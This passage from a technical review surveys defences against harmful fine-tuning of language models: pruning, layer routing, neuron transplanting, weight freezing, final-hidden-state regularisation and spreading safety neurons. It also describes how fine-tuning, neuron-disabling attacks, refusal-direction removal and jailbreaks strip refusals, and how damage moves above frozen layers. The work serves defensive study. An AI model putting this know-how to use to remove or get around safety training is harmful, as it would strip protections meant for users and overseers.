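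Because Antidote removes the same share of weights whatever happened during fine-tuning, it also prunes models that need no repair. When the film-review data contained no harmful examples, pruning left unsafe responses at about the same level (52.9% against 52.3%) and lowered accuracy from 95.87% to 93.58%. This matters because providers rarely know which models or examples were compromised, which *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) raises as an objection to repair. A provider could avoid the problem by pruning every model, but honest customers would lose accuracy without gaining safety.

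### SLDR: two layers and a router

SLDR (Selective Layers Recovery and Dynamic Routing) tries to avoid this loss by keeping the customer's model intact and using a repaired version only for prompts that look harmful. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, choose which layers to repair by testing the aligned model before the customer's fine-tuning. They strengthen or weaken one layer at a time, multiplying its weights by 1 + a or 1 − a, with a equal to 0.1 or 0.2. They then count how many harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, such as one about how to "kill time", the model refuses. The layer's score is

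κ = (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / a

taking the larger result of the two values of a. If strengthening a layer by 10% gives 30 refusals and weakening it by 10% gives 10, the score is 200. A positive score means that strengthening the layer makes the model refuse more, and a negative score means that it makes the model refuse less.

SLDR selects the layers with the highest and lowest scores. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are layers 14 (+200) and 13 (−185) of 32, counting from 1. Both are among the five consecutive layers where Orgad and colleagues could remove refusal from the same model by pruning. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods measure quite different things. But SLDR's test is designed to find layers that affect refusal, so it provides no evidence about where harmful answers come from.

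After the customer's fine-tuning, SLDR uses ordinary SFT to train a LoRA module on the two layers, with 100 harmful requests and safe responses as data. For each new prompt, the router compares the hidden state of the last token with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. If it is on average more similar to the harmful ones, the router switches the module on. Otherwise, the customer's version answers unchanged. SLDR compares refusal counts to select layers and harmful with harmless prompts to route, but it never compares a safe response with an unsafe one.

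Zhang and colleagues also reran Antidote and Lisa, along with BDS, a newer fine-tuning-stage defence that gives suspicious training examples less weight. The first column averages results over five shares of harmful data, from 0% to 20%, and the other two columns show results at 10%. Each cell shows unsafe responses, then task accuracy, both in per cent.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | Llama-3.1-8B, news topics | Mistral-7B, film reviews |
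|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 11.54 / 92.39 | 14.30 / 83.00 | 49.40 / 95.18 |
| Lisa | 1.70 / 74.17 | 1.60 / 70.40 | 12.80 / 84.86 |
| BDS | 1.68 / 91.79 | 2.10 / 81.50 | 8.60 / 94.38 |
| Antidote | 1.50 / 84.86 | 1.30 / 71.50 | 7.10 / 92.89 |
| SLDR | 0.08 / 92.32 | 0.10 / 83.00 | 0.10 / 95.07 |

Antidote looks much safer here than in its own paper, but the conditions are easier. The models start out better aligned, and the fine-tuning uses fewer examples and a lower learning rate. On Llama-3.1, Antidote brings the model back to the 1.50% of unsafe responses it gave before any fine-tuning, so SLDR can improve on it by at most 1.5 percentage points. The two methods differ more in accuracy. Llama-3.1 classified 70.64% of the film reviews correctly before fine-tuning and about 92% afterwards, and Antidote loses roughly a third of that gain.

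BDS matches Antidote's safety fairly closely while keeping more accuracy, which weakens the case for pruning after fine-tuning. But repair did better in one test, where Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1's weights instead of using LoRA. BDS left 47.7% of responses unsafe, while the repair method SLDR left 1.1%. This fits the argument that a repair made after fine-tuning depends less on how the damage arose.

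#### What the layers and the router contribute

The choice of layers makes little difference in SLDR's tests. On Mistral, training the two selected layers gave 0.10% unsafe responses, and training the other layers instead gave 0.20%, with almost the same accuracy. On Qwen2.5, the figures were 0.20% and 0.90%. Training the highest-scoring layer alone matched the pair on Qwen2.5, and training the lowest-scoring layer alone did slightly better than the pair on Mistral, although Zhang and colleagues call it essential to select both.

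The router matters more. Without it, accuracy on news topics fell from 84.3% to 72.7%, about the level that Antidote reached in a slightly smaller run. Accuracy on film reviews fell less, from 93.0% to 91.4%. ToxEdit depended on its classifier in the same way. A provider could also put a router in front of Antidote's pruned model, which would make the comparison of the two repairs fairer.

Once a router can identify harmful prompts, it is unclear how much the repaired layers add, because the system could return a stock refusal instead. *HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and uses a small separate network, generated for each customised model, to send harmful prompts to a refusal. Unsafe responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% of the fine-tuned model's on average. The repaired layers might still help when the router mistakes a harmless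 prompt for a harmful one, since the model could answer it properly. That would need testing with prompts that sound harmful but are not.

SLDR's router separated harmful requests from news articles perfectly, but that is an easy test. SLDR did less well against jailbreaks. With translated requests, 61.53% of the repaired model's responses were unsafe, compared with 66.82% for the undefended model. With hand-written jailbreak prompts, the figures were 15.53% and 18.24%, compared with 12.94% for the original model. Zhang and colleagues did not test prompts designed to fool the router. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* notes a similar gap in the tests of a defence that freezes layers.

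### Transplanting neurons from a safer model

Instead of deleting weights, one can replace them. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, build a reference model that is safer than the one the customer started from. They train one LoRA module with SFT (W₀) and continue from it with preference training (Wₐ), then extrapolate beyond the second:

reference = Wₐ + 0.9 × (Wₐ − W₀)

They select the weights that matter most for safe responses in this reference, find the layers where fine-tuning changed those weights most, and copy the reference values back. For Llama3-8B fine-tuned on film reviews with 5% harmful examples, this cut unsafe responses from 56.6% to 20.4% without lowering accuracy.

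Copying randomly chosen weights instead gave 46.1%, so the selection accounts for most of the benefit, unlike in Antidote. However, Li and colleagues found in 2026 that NLSR's selection varies with the dataset. The safe reference values probably help too, since Antidote can only replace a useful weight with zero.

### What repair adds, and the data it needs

Repair can follow a defence from an earlier stage, but combining them helped only slightly in the one direct test. On film reviews, Antidote alone left an average of 63.43% of responses unsafe. Adding Vaccine beforehand lowered this to 60.97% without reducing accuracy, and adding Lisa instead lowered it to 61.20% with a small loss of accuracy. Using all three gave 62.67%, which is worse than combining Antidote with either one.

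Seth and colleagues compared the types of defence on models that harmless training had made less safe. Their repair method added a safety task vector to the finished model. They also tested a constrained fine-tuning method, which repeats the customer's training from the original model, and an unlearning method, which trains the finished model away from harmful content. Mathematics training did little damage to Llama-3.1-8B, and repair raised its refusals to 96.7%, slightly above the 93.7% that each of the other methods reached. Code training cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusals to 13.6%, and repair raised them to only 68.0%, compared with 89.0% for constrained fine-tuning and 99.1% for unlearning. Constrained fine-tuning had an advantage because it started from the undamaged model. These figures count only refusals of harmful requests, so they do not measure over-refusal.

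Repair reduces the need for training and access more than the need for safety data. Unlike constrained fine-tuning, it does not require the provider to have the customer's dataset or control the training run. But SLDR learns from harmful requests paired with safe responses, as Lisa does. Only 30 examples were enough to reduce unsafe responses to 0.3% on film reviews. NLSR uses 2,000 preference pairs, as DPO would, plus 2,000 safe answers for SFT. Antidote needs harmful answers, although tests in its paper suggest that the customer's data would work almost as well.

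The data also have to cover the specific harm that fine-tuning caused. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, and a weight repair raised it to 93.5%. On fair-lending test prompts, however, the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8% after fine-tuning, and the repair lowered it only to 91.7%. A provider who tested only general refusals would have concluded that the repaired model was safer than the original.

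## Training or freezing only the selected weights (ESI), and whether damage goes around them

Antidote and its successors change a model after fine-tuning has damaged it. Developers can also use localisation to choose which weights to change during training. They can train only the weights that matter most for safety, or freeze those weights while the model learns something else. Qi and colleagues do both, using a score they call Expected Safety Impact (ESI).

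### Scoring weights with a judge model

ESI scores a weight by its effect on the safety of whatever the model itself writes. The starting point is an average over harmful prompts,

S = average of s(y)

where y is the model's response and s(y) is the probability, according to a judge model, that the response is safe. The score of a weight w is

ESI = | σ × ∂S/∂w |

Here σ is a standard deviation, used as a proxy for how far the weight is likely to move during training. A single weight in a single checkpoint has no spread, so σ is presumably the standard deviation of all the weights in its matrix. If so, the ranking of weights within a matrix depends only on the gradient, and σ only affects comparisons between matrices.

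Replacing w with σ matters most for weights near zero. Suppose w is 0.001, σ is 0.02 and the gradient is −0.5. Multiplying the weight by its gradient gives a score with magnitude 0.0005, because deleting such a small weight changes little. ESI gives 0.01, because training could move the weight much further than deletion would.

The gradient is hard to compute because a model writes by choosing one token at a time, and this step can't be differentiated. Qi and colleagues replace each chosen token with a weighted mixture of all tokens, usually made up almost entirely of one token. They convert the mixture to the vocabulary of the judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, by matching identical tokens. They can then trace the judge's verdict back to every weight in the model that wrote the response. The prompts come from AdvBench. A second judge led to similar results.

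ESI uses neither contrast pairs nor a benign reference set, so the distinction between safe and unsafe comes entirely from the judge. It also ignores the sign of the effect, so both refusal weights and harmful-generation weights can score highly. This would be a serious flaw in a pruning method, but it matters less for choosing which weights to train or freeze.

To check the ranking, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. It was 15.6% with noise in a random 1% of weights, and 37.6% with noise in the weights chosen by the best of four other scores. They counted a request as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response the highest of five harmfulness ratings, so the noise can't have reduced the model to gibberish. The comparison is less fair to Wei and colleagues' score, which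 Qi and colleagues used without its second ranking on ordinary text.

In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, many of the critical weights are in the middle layers, in the feed-forward blocks and the attention blocks' value matrices, which determine what information one token passes to later ones. (These are different from the MLP value matrices that DINM edits.) The middle layers are also roughly where pruning removed refusal from Llama. In mixture-of-experts models, which split each feed-forward block into many "experts" and run only a few of them per token, the critical weights are mostly in the experts of late layers. Experts hold most of such a model's weights, which may partly explain why most critical weights are in experts, but not why those experts are in late layers.

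### Training 1% of the weights

Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET) is ordinary SFT on safe responses, except that it updates only the 1% of weights with the highest ESI. Qi and colleagues ran it for 100 steps, with 800 examples in total, on three base models without safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after training on refusals, first for plain requests and then for requests with jailbreaks. SN-Tune selects its 1% by a different score, and SafeLoRA restricts LoRA's changes to directions associated with earlier safety training.

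| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.4 / 77.2 | 55.1 / 67.6 | 41.2 / 62.5 |
| Random 1% | 61.2 / 64.8 | 46.2 / 59.1 | 32.7 / 55.1 |
| LoRA | 31.8 / 49.6 | 23.4 / 41.6 | 18.4 / 38.6 |
| SN-Tune | 29.7 / 47.5 | 21.8 / 39.9 | 17.0 / 36.9 |
| SafeLoRA | 25.4 / 43.1 | 17.9 / 33.8 | 13.6 / 30.9 |
| SET | 7.2 / 20.1 | 4.1 / 10.1 | 5.2 / 14.3 |
| All weights | 6.0 / 18.7 | 2.9 / 8.9 | 4.0 / 12.9 |

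Across the first dataset and a second whose safe responses contain written-out reasoning, SET cut successful harmful requests by 66% to 93%. The abstract's "over 50%" is therefore accurate as a relative reduction, though the drop was not always over 50 percentage points. SET did much better than training a random 1% of the weights, which is good evidence that the selection matters. Its advantage over LoRA is less convincing, because LoRA probably needed more steps or a higher learning rate. Training all the weights did far better than LoRA on the same data.

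Training all the weights was also slightly safer than SET every time, by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The argument for SET therefore depends on utility. Qi and colleagues report that full fine-tuning lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, while SET left them almost unchanged. But they measured these scores on instruction-tuned models and the safety gains on base models. They also did not measure over-refusal, which is a concern when every training example is a refusal.

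### Keeping the critical weights fixed

Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA) instead freezes the critical weights while a safe model learns a new task. In the experiments, it trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI and froze the other 90%, which is many more than the critical weights. Qi and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models for 1,000 steps on news topics, medical questions or mathematics problems. They compared SPA with training a random 10% of weights and with RSN-Tune, which selects its 10% by another score.

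| | Rise in successful plain requests (points) | Rise in successful requests with jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 8.8 to 11.4 | 15.3 to 17.8 |
| RSN-Tune | 7.7 to 9.9 | 13.6 to 15.6 |
| SPA | 0.1 to 1.1 | 1.7 to 2.0 |

According to the paper's summary, SPA keeps the safety loss within 1%. That is about right for plain requests, but the loss under jailbreaks is about twice as large. Even so, the protection is impressive, and it did not reduce task performance. On news topics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 90.5% accuracy with SPA and 89.8% with a random 10% of the weights.

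These tests used only harmless training data, which does not specifically train the model to comply with harmful requests. Training on harmful examples does, and it could push many low-scoring weights in the same harmful direction until their small effects add up. It could also move the model so far that the original scores no longer apply, because the gradient in ESI estimates the effect of small changes to the original model.

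### Freezing layers on six models

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests this possibility with whole layers instead of individual weights. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune an aligned model on harmful examples until it stops refusing.
2. Find where refusal can be recovered. Run the original and the damaged model on the same text, and replace the damaged model's hidden state at one layer with the original's. The transition depth is the earliest layer at which this brings back at least half of the refusals that the original model's final hidden state would.
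3. Start again from the original model, freeze every layer up to about that depth, and repeat the harmful fine-tuning on the remaining layers.

The table shows the results with 100 harmful examples, as ranges over three runs. Llama Guard judged which responses were unsafe.

| | Layers frozen | Refusals, original model (%) | Refusals, layers frozen (%) | Unsafe, nothing frozen (%) | Unsafe, layers frozen (%) |
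|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

Freezing did not preserve refusals on any model, but it made the responses less harmful. The models more often repeated the request and then remarked that it was illegal or unethical, without using stock refusal phrases. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost none of this benefit, so the location matters somewhat.

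Freezing works much better when there are only a few harmful examples. With five, Llama still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests if the layers were frozen, and at most 5% if they weren't. With 25, the protection had collapsed. A more realistic test used 100 training examples, most of them harmless. When 5 of them were harmful, the frozen model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned the task. When 15 were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing is therefore useful against accidental contamination, but not against someone who chooses how much harmful data to include.

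The experimenters also retested SPPFT, which freezes a band of middle layers. Its original tests used ordinary instructions or data with a hidden trigger. After training on 100 harmful examples, the four models with published bands refused at most 19% of harmful requests, about the same as with an equally wide band frozen elsewhere.

#### Where the damage went

Freezing the first 18 layers of Llama moved the transition depth from layer 16 to layer 28 or 29 (counting from 1). Some shift was unavoidable because the two models are identical throughout the frozen layers, but the transition could have occurred at the first trainable layer. Instead, it occurred ten or more layers above the frozen ones, compared with two to nine layers above in the other five models.

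The Llama result is good evidence that the damage moved. In the unrestricted run, training altered the upper layers too, but restoring the hidden state at layer 16 brought refusal back, so the changes above that layer were not enough to stop the model refusing. When training could alter only the upper layers, its changes there were enough. The transition depth correctly describes where one training run did its damage, but a defender can't use it to predict where the next run will do so.

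OLMo-2-13B is a partial exception. When only one layer could be trained, it kept 90% to 96% of its refusals and gave no unsafe responses. Four other models lost almost all their refusals under the same restriction, though some of their responses still refused in other words. All the runs used a single source of harmful data, so other data might spread the damage differently.

#### Harmful prompts remain recognisable

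As in Tian and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the damaged models' hidden states. The experimenters trained the classifier on each original model and applied it unchanged to the damaged versions. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 over 72 tests, where guessing would give 0.5. A classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84, and the hidden-state classifier beat it in 67 of the 72 tests.

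This is weaker evidence of surviving safety than it seems. Three base models that had never had safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for their aligned versions. Most of the separation therefore comes from pretraining, and there is little reason to expect harmful fine-tuning to erase it. The scores also can't be used directly to flag harmful prompts, because fine-tuning shifted the scores of all prompts together. In 49 of the 72 tests, the original cut-off between harmful and harmless prompts was right at most 60% of the time. Resetting the cut-off with harmless prompts helped in many cases, but it doesn't make the model refuse.

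These results give reason to doubt SPA but don't refute it, because the layer experiments left whole layers trainable, while SPA freezes weights scattered across the network and trains only the least sensitive tenth. A direct test would run SPA on the same mixtures of harmless and harmful data and report how many harmful examples it withstands.

### The redundancy argument

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, offer a general explanation for such failures. A language model has far more weights than it needs for any one behaviour, so many different weight changes can produce the same harmful answers. A defence that blocks some of those changes leaves the others available.

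They tested three kinds of constraint by training models on harmful examples while enforcing each one:

- Distance. They kept the weights close to the original model's. Between steps 60 and 600 the distance hardly changed (0.90 and 0.88), but unsafe responses rose from 8% to 73%. Ordinary training on a harmless task moved the weights more than twice as far.
- Direction. They allowed each matrix to respond to only one randomly chosen input direction. Harmful behaviour came back in every trial.
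- Hidden states. They limited how far the hidden states could drift. Unsafe responses rose from 12% to 59% while the drift stayed at about 35, which was less than harmless training caused.

The first and third tests show that the total size of a change is a poor indicator of safety. The second supports redundancy more directly, because a random direction would almost certainly miss a harmful direction if such directions were rare. This test is less restrictive than it sounds, however, because training could still set a separate value for every output of every matrix it changed. None of the three tests freezes a selected region, so they support the explanation for layer freezing's failure only indirectly.

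#### Fixing the last hidden state

If training can go around any constraint inside the network, Lu and colleagues argue, the constraint belongs where all the routes meet. That place is the final hidden state, h. The output embeddings that turn it into token scores stay frozen, so whatever happens in earlier layers can affect the next word only through h. Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), records h for a few harmful prompts in the original model and penalises any movement away from it during fine-tuning:

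L = L_task + λ × average of ‖h_new − h_original‖²

SBR needs harmful prompts but no responses, and it doesn't select weights. The main tests used eight prompts and a λ of 50. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs on four tasks, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Booster, like Vaccine, hardens the model before fine-tuning, while DeepAlign limits how much the probabilities of output tokens change.

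| | Unsafe responses (%) | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Booster | 62.33 | 73.66 |
| Lisa | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| DeepAlign | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| SBR | 5.68 | 78.17 |

A single harmful prompt was enough to cut unsafe responses on film reviews from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how closely harmful prompts cluster in the final hidden state. The average distance from the chosen prompt was 2.5 for other harmful prompts and 6.8 for harmless ones.

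Their most informative experiment applied the same penalty at other layers. The share of unsafe responses was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at the last layer, 32. Training could apparently rebuild the harmful answer with only two layers left above the penalty, which fits the finding that damage moves above a frozen region. The sharp change at the last layer resembles DINM's on Mistral, and both may reflect that layer's direct influence on the output.

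SBR also constrains the model less than the argument implies. It fixes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model chooses the first token of its response, but does not directly constrain later tokens. This works against harmful fine-tuning because a response that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, but the model may still have the ability to write the harmful answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SBR does not address jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged. Like other defences applied during fine-tuning, it also cannot protect openly released weights.

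### Spreading safety over more neurons

Redundancy can also help the defender. If many sets of weights can support harmful answers, many should also be able to support refusals. If a model used more of them, its refusals would be harder to remove by disabling a few neurons. Two methods from 2026 are meant to achieve this by switching off the current safety neurons during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without them.

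*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) combines this with fine-tuning on a customer's task. Every 200 steps, the method trains a linear classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and selects the 5% of neurons that contribute most to classifying a prompt as harmful. The model then learns to refuse harmful prompts both with and without these neurons, while a KL penalty keeps its outputs similar in both cases. As other neurons take over, the next round of classifiers can select those too.

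After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on film reviews, an attack that disables safety neurons succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 4% of the time with NeuronGuard. NeuronGuard also reduced the success rate of five jailbreaks to 1% or less. With SafeNeuron, an earlier method that selects neurons once and freezes them, the neuron attack succeeded 22% of the time. When Gao and colleagues put SafeNeuron's fixed selection into their own method, NeuronGuard, the attack's success rate rose from 4% to 29%. They credit NeuronGuard's repeated selection for the difference, but the two methods also choose neurons in different ways.

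Accuracy on film reviews barely changed, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems dropped from 65% to 58%. These scores come from the tasks the models had just learned, so they would not reveal a general tendency to refuse. The paper also proves that NeuronGuard lowers an upper bound on the attack's success. The experiments are better evidence than this proof, which assumes the attacker cannot reach neurons that were switched off in training, although they are active again in the finished model.

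Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, use DPO instead. Their method, ABS-Align, selects safety neurons once, by comparing how strongly they respond to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. During training it switches them off in stages, starting with the most important, until all are off, then restores them at the end. The table shows results before and after ABS-Align. The first two columns are StrongREJECT scores, the third is the average success rate of ten jailbreaks, and the fourth is the share of 100 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused.

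| | Safety neurons disabled | Refusal direction removed | Jailbreaks (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6 → 13.2 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3 → 17.8 | 5 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1 → 33.0 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8 → 27.2 | 3 → 1 |

The controls are good. On Gemma, DPO without switching off any neurons lowered the first score only to 0.52, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons at once lowered it to 0.38, and switching them off gradually lowered it to 0.23. So selecting the right neurons accounts for much of the benefit, even though the aim is to make the model depend on them less. The over-refusal figures are less reassuring than they look, because the training data included 150 other prompts from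 the same benchmark.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko note that they do not directly measure how widely safety is spread. The first column comes from rerunning the neuron-finding method used in training on the finished model. A different method still scored 0.44 on Qwen3-4B, so some of the protection may be specific to the method used in training. But letting that first method disable three times as many neurons raised its score only to 0.25–0.39 across the four models, well below the scores without ABS-Align.

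Both papers consider attacks on a finished model, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude harmful fine-tuning. A model that can refuse without its original safety neurons might withstand fine-tuning on more harmful examples, because training would have more to undo. But harmful fine-tuning can change all the neurons that support refusal at once, whereas an attack that disables a selected few cannot. Repeating the layer-freezing study's tests with 5 to 100 harmful examples on a model trained with either method would show whether spreading safety across more neurons raises the number of examples needed to undo it.

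## Do different datasets point to the same parameters?

A method that freezes or trains a localised region must first choose that region by running the model on a set of examples. If the region is a fixed part of the model, developers who start from different harmful prompts should find roughly the same weights. Li and colleagues tested this for four methods of finding refusal weights, using ten datasets for each. The weights selected with different datasets overlapped much less than would be expected if they formed a fixed "safety region".

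Borrowing from research on knowledge editing, they argue that a meaningful region should meet three criteria:

- Reliability. Changing the region makes the model more or less safe.
- Locality. Changing the region leaves unrelated abilities alone.
- Convergent identifiability. Different safety datasets lead to the same region, even if they cover different kinds of harm.

Researchers usually test reliability and locality, because a defence that lacks either is useless. A method can get good safety scores without convergent identifiability, which is probably why nobody had checked it. Three of the four methods each relied on a single dataset. Wei and colleagues, who proposed the fourth, drew several samples of prompts but did not compare the weights selected using each sample.

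### Overlap across ten datasets

Li and colleagues measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which for two sets is the same as Jaccard similarity. If two datasets each select 100 weights and have 60 in common, they select 140 different weights in total, so the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. For ten datasets, the IoU is the number of weights that all ten select divided by the number that at least one selects.

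For each method, one dataset was the original and the other nine were samples from a public collection of harmful questions. SNIP and Wanda, the two scores that Wei and colleagues used, rank individual weights. The neuron method is the one SN-Tune uses, and NLSR ranks the weights of a LoRA module. The table gives ranges across models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For the last column, the experimenters also ran each method on ordinary instructions and removed the weights it selected there.

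| | Examples per dataset | IoU of ten selections | IoU without utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 2,000 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The drop in the last column shows that much of the original agreement came from weights the model uses for any text, not that the safety-specific weights were less stable than they first appeared. Suppose that 40 of the 60 shared weights in the example also matter for ordinary text. Removing them leaves 20 shared weights out of 100, and the IoU falls from 0.43 to 0.20, even though the other weights are unchanged. The last column is therefore the better guide to how well the datasets agree on safety-specific weights.

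A high IoU doesn't prove that a safety region exists either. Wanda's score depends partly on the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset. Ranking weights by size alone would give a perfect IoU of 1 without using any information about safety. This shared dependence on size probably explains much of Wanda's lead over SNIP.

#### The layer method

The remaining method, SafeLayer, looks for a band of consecutive layers in two stages. The first stage compares hidden states for pairs of prompts and finds where they become less similar for a harmless and a harmful prompt than for two harmless prompts. Li and colleagues reproduced this stage and got similar curves for all ten datasets.

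SafeLayer then sets the exact edges of the band by scaling the weights of a candidate band up or down and counting how many harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model refuses. Li and colleagues could not reproduce this stage. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they tried both a keyword search and GPT-4 as a judge. Neither matched the published number of refusals, even for the unmodified Llama 2. The upper edge also changed with the set of alarming-sounding prompts they used. On Llama 3, for example, refusals peaked with the band ending at layer 13, 16 or 28.

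So the models start to separate harmful from harmless prompts at a consistent depth, but a developer can't use that depth to decide which layers to freeze. The failure also casts some doubt on SLDR, which scales one layer at a time and counts refusals of similar prompts, because its choice of layers might change with the prompts.

### Does low overlap rule out a stable region?

Li and colleagues conclude that current techniques don't reliably find a stable region that is independent of the dataset, and their results support this. They also suggest that such a region may not exist. That is a much stronger claim, and low IoU is weak evidence for it.

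One reason is that the measure requires all ten selections to agree. Suppose that every dataset selects the same 60 weights plus 40 of its own. Any two selections have an IoU of 0.43, but all ten together have an IoU of only 60/460, or 0.13, even though they share the same 60 weights. SNIP's IoU for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat is 0.29, which means that between 31% and 80% of each selection is common to all ten. The exact share depends on how much the other weights overlap, but even 31% is substantial.

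The overlap is also far above chance. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an IoU of about 0.005, and ten random selections would almost certainly have no weight in common. Some overlap above chance is expected, though, because any two sets of English sentences will activate many of the same weights. A more informative baseline would be ten datasets for another ability, such as arithmetic. If those also gave an IoU of about 0.3, the instability would come from the scoring method and have little to do with safety.

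By contrast, NLSR's 0.01 on Mistral does indicate little overlap, because at most 9% of each selection can be common to all ten. But individual LoRA weights are a poor basis for comparison, because swapping two columns of LoRA's matrix B along with the matching rows of A leaves their product unchanged. Two training runs can therefore make the same change to the model with their important weights in different places. Comparing the products would avoid this problem.

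#### Ten datasets from two sources

For SNIP, Wanda and the neuron method, the nine added datasets all come from one collection, while the original comes from elsewhere. Li and colleagues show the effect of this difference by adding datasets one at a time, using the neuron method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with utility weights removed. The IoU fell by only 3.3% when the tenth dataset was another sample from the collection, but by 23.7% when it was the original dataset.

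They read this as a failure to converge. It could equally mean that samples from one source do converge, but that each source has its own bias. Two sources are too few to tell whether a third would lower the overlap again or whether the original dataset is unusual. Either way, this is a problem for developers, who can't choose which harmful requests users will send.

The subject of the prompts has some influence too. In another test, each dataset covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or human trafficking. SNIP and Wanda selected more similar weights for datasets with more similar questions (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). These correlations come from only five types of harm, which make ten pairs, and for SNIP on the 7B model they could be due to chance. For the neuron method, tested on twelve types, the correlations were weaker (0.12 to 0.28).

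### Different weights with the same effect

Low overlap would matter less if deleting different selections of weights had the same effect. A lamp goes out whether its cable is cut near the plug or near the bulb. Likewise, if refusing a request takes a long series of steps, deleting weights at any step could stop the refusal.

Orgad and colleagues deleted the top-ranked harmful-generation weights and, as a control, a lower-ranked set. The two sets do not overlap (their IoU is zero), yet deleting either had a fairly similar effect on harmfulness in Llama. The effects were not similar in the Qwen models, so the weights are not fully interchangeable.

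They also removed refusal from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways, once with Wei and colleagues' method and once by deleting weights whose removal makes harmful answers more probable. Refusals fell to 11% with the first set and to 6% with the second. They report that the two sets overlap by only 0.02%, but this figure is misleading because one set is about 2,600 times larger than the other. Their IoU could not exceed 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. If the 0.02% is an IoU, about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger.

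Selections can also differ because neurons duplicate one another. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that predict whether a model's answer is made up, using a classifier that is penalised for using many neurons. If two neurons always activate together, the classifier needs only one of them, and which one it selects can depend on small differences in the data. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection. The IoU between the selections from three sets of questions was 0.29, 0.08 and 0, but a classifier trained on any one set still did better than chance on the others. Even resampling the same questions gave an average IoU of only 0.45 to 0.69.

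This explanation does not directly apply to SNIP or Wanda, which score each weight separately and would give duplicates similar scores. For them, near-ties are a likelier cause, since a slight change in the examples can push a weight above or below the cut-off. Cavus and colleagues recommend resampling as a routine check, and it would be useful here too. If the weights selected using a dataset barely overlap with those selected using a resampled copy of it, a mismatch with another dataset's weights is weak evidence about safety.

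A selection can also stay useful after fine-tuning. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, choose neurons with a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then train only those neurons. In ten fine-tuned models, they trained the neurons they had selected in the base models, which cut the average attack success rate from 53.8% to 0.8%. Developers may therefore not need to select neurons again for every version of a model, but the result does not show that another dataset would have led to the same neurons.

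Low overlap is a bigger problem for freezing than for pruning. Pruning can disable a behaviour by removing any one part it depends on, but freezing has to protect every part to preserve it. If a developer freezes only the weights found with one dataset, the other weights that a second dataset would have found remain unprotected. Li and colleagues also suggest that a model may compensate for a frozen region by using other neurons, which would be consistent with the damage that moved to layers above the frozen ones.

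### Looking for directions instead of weights

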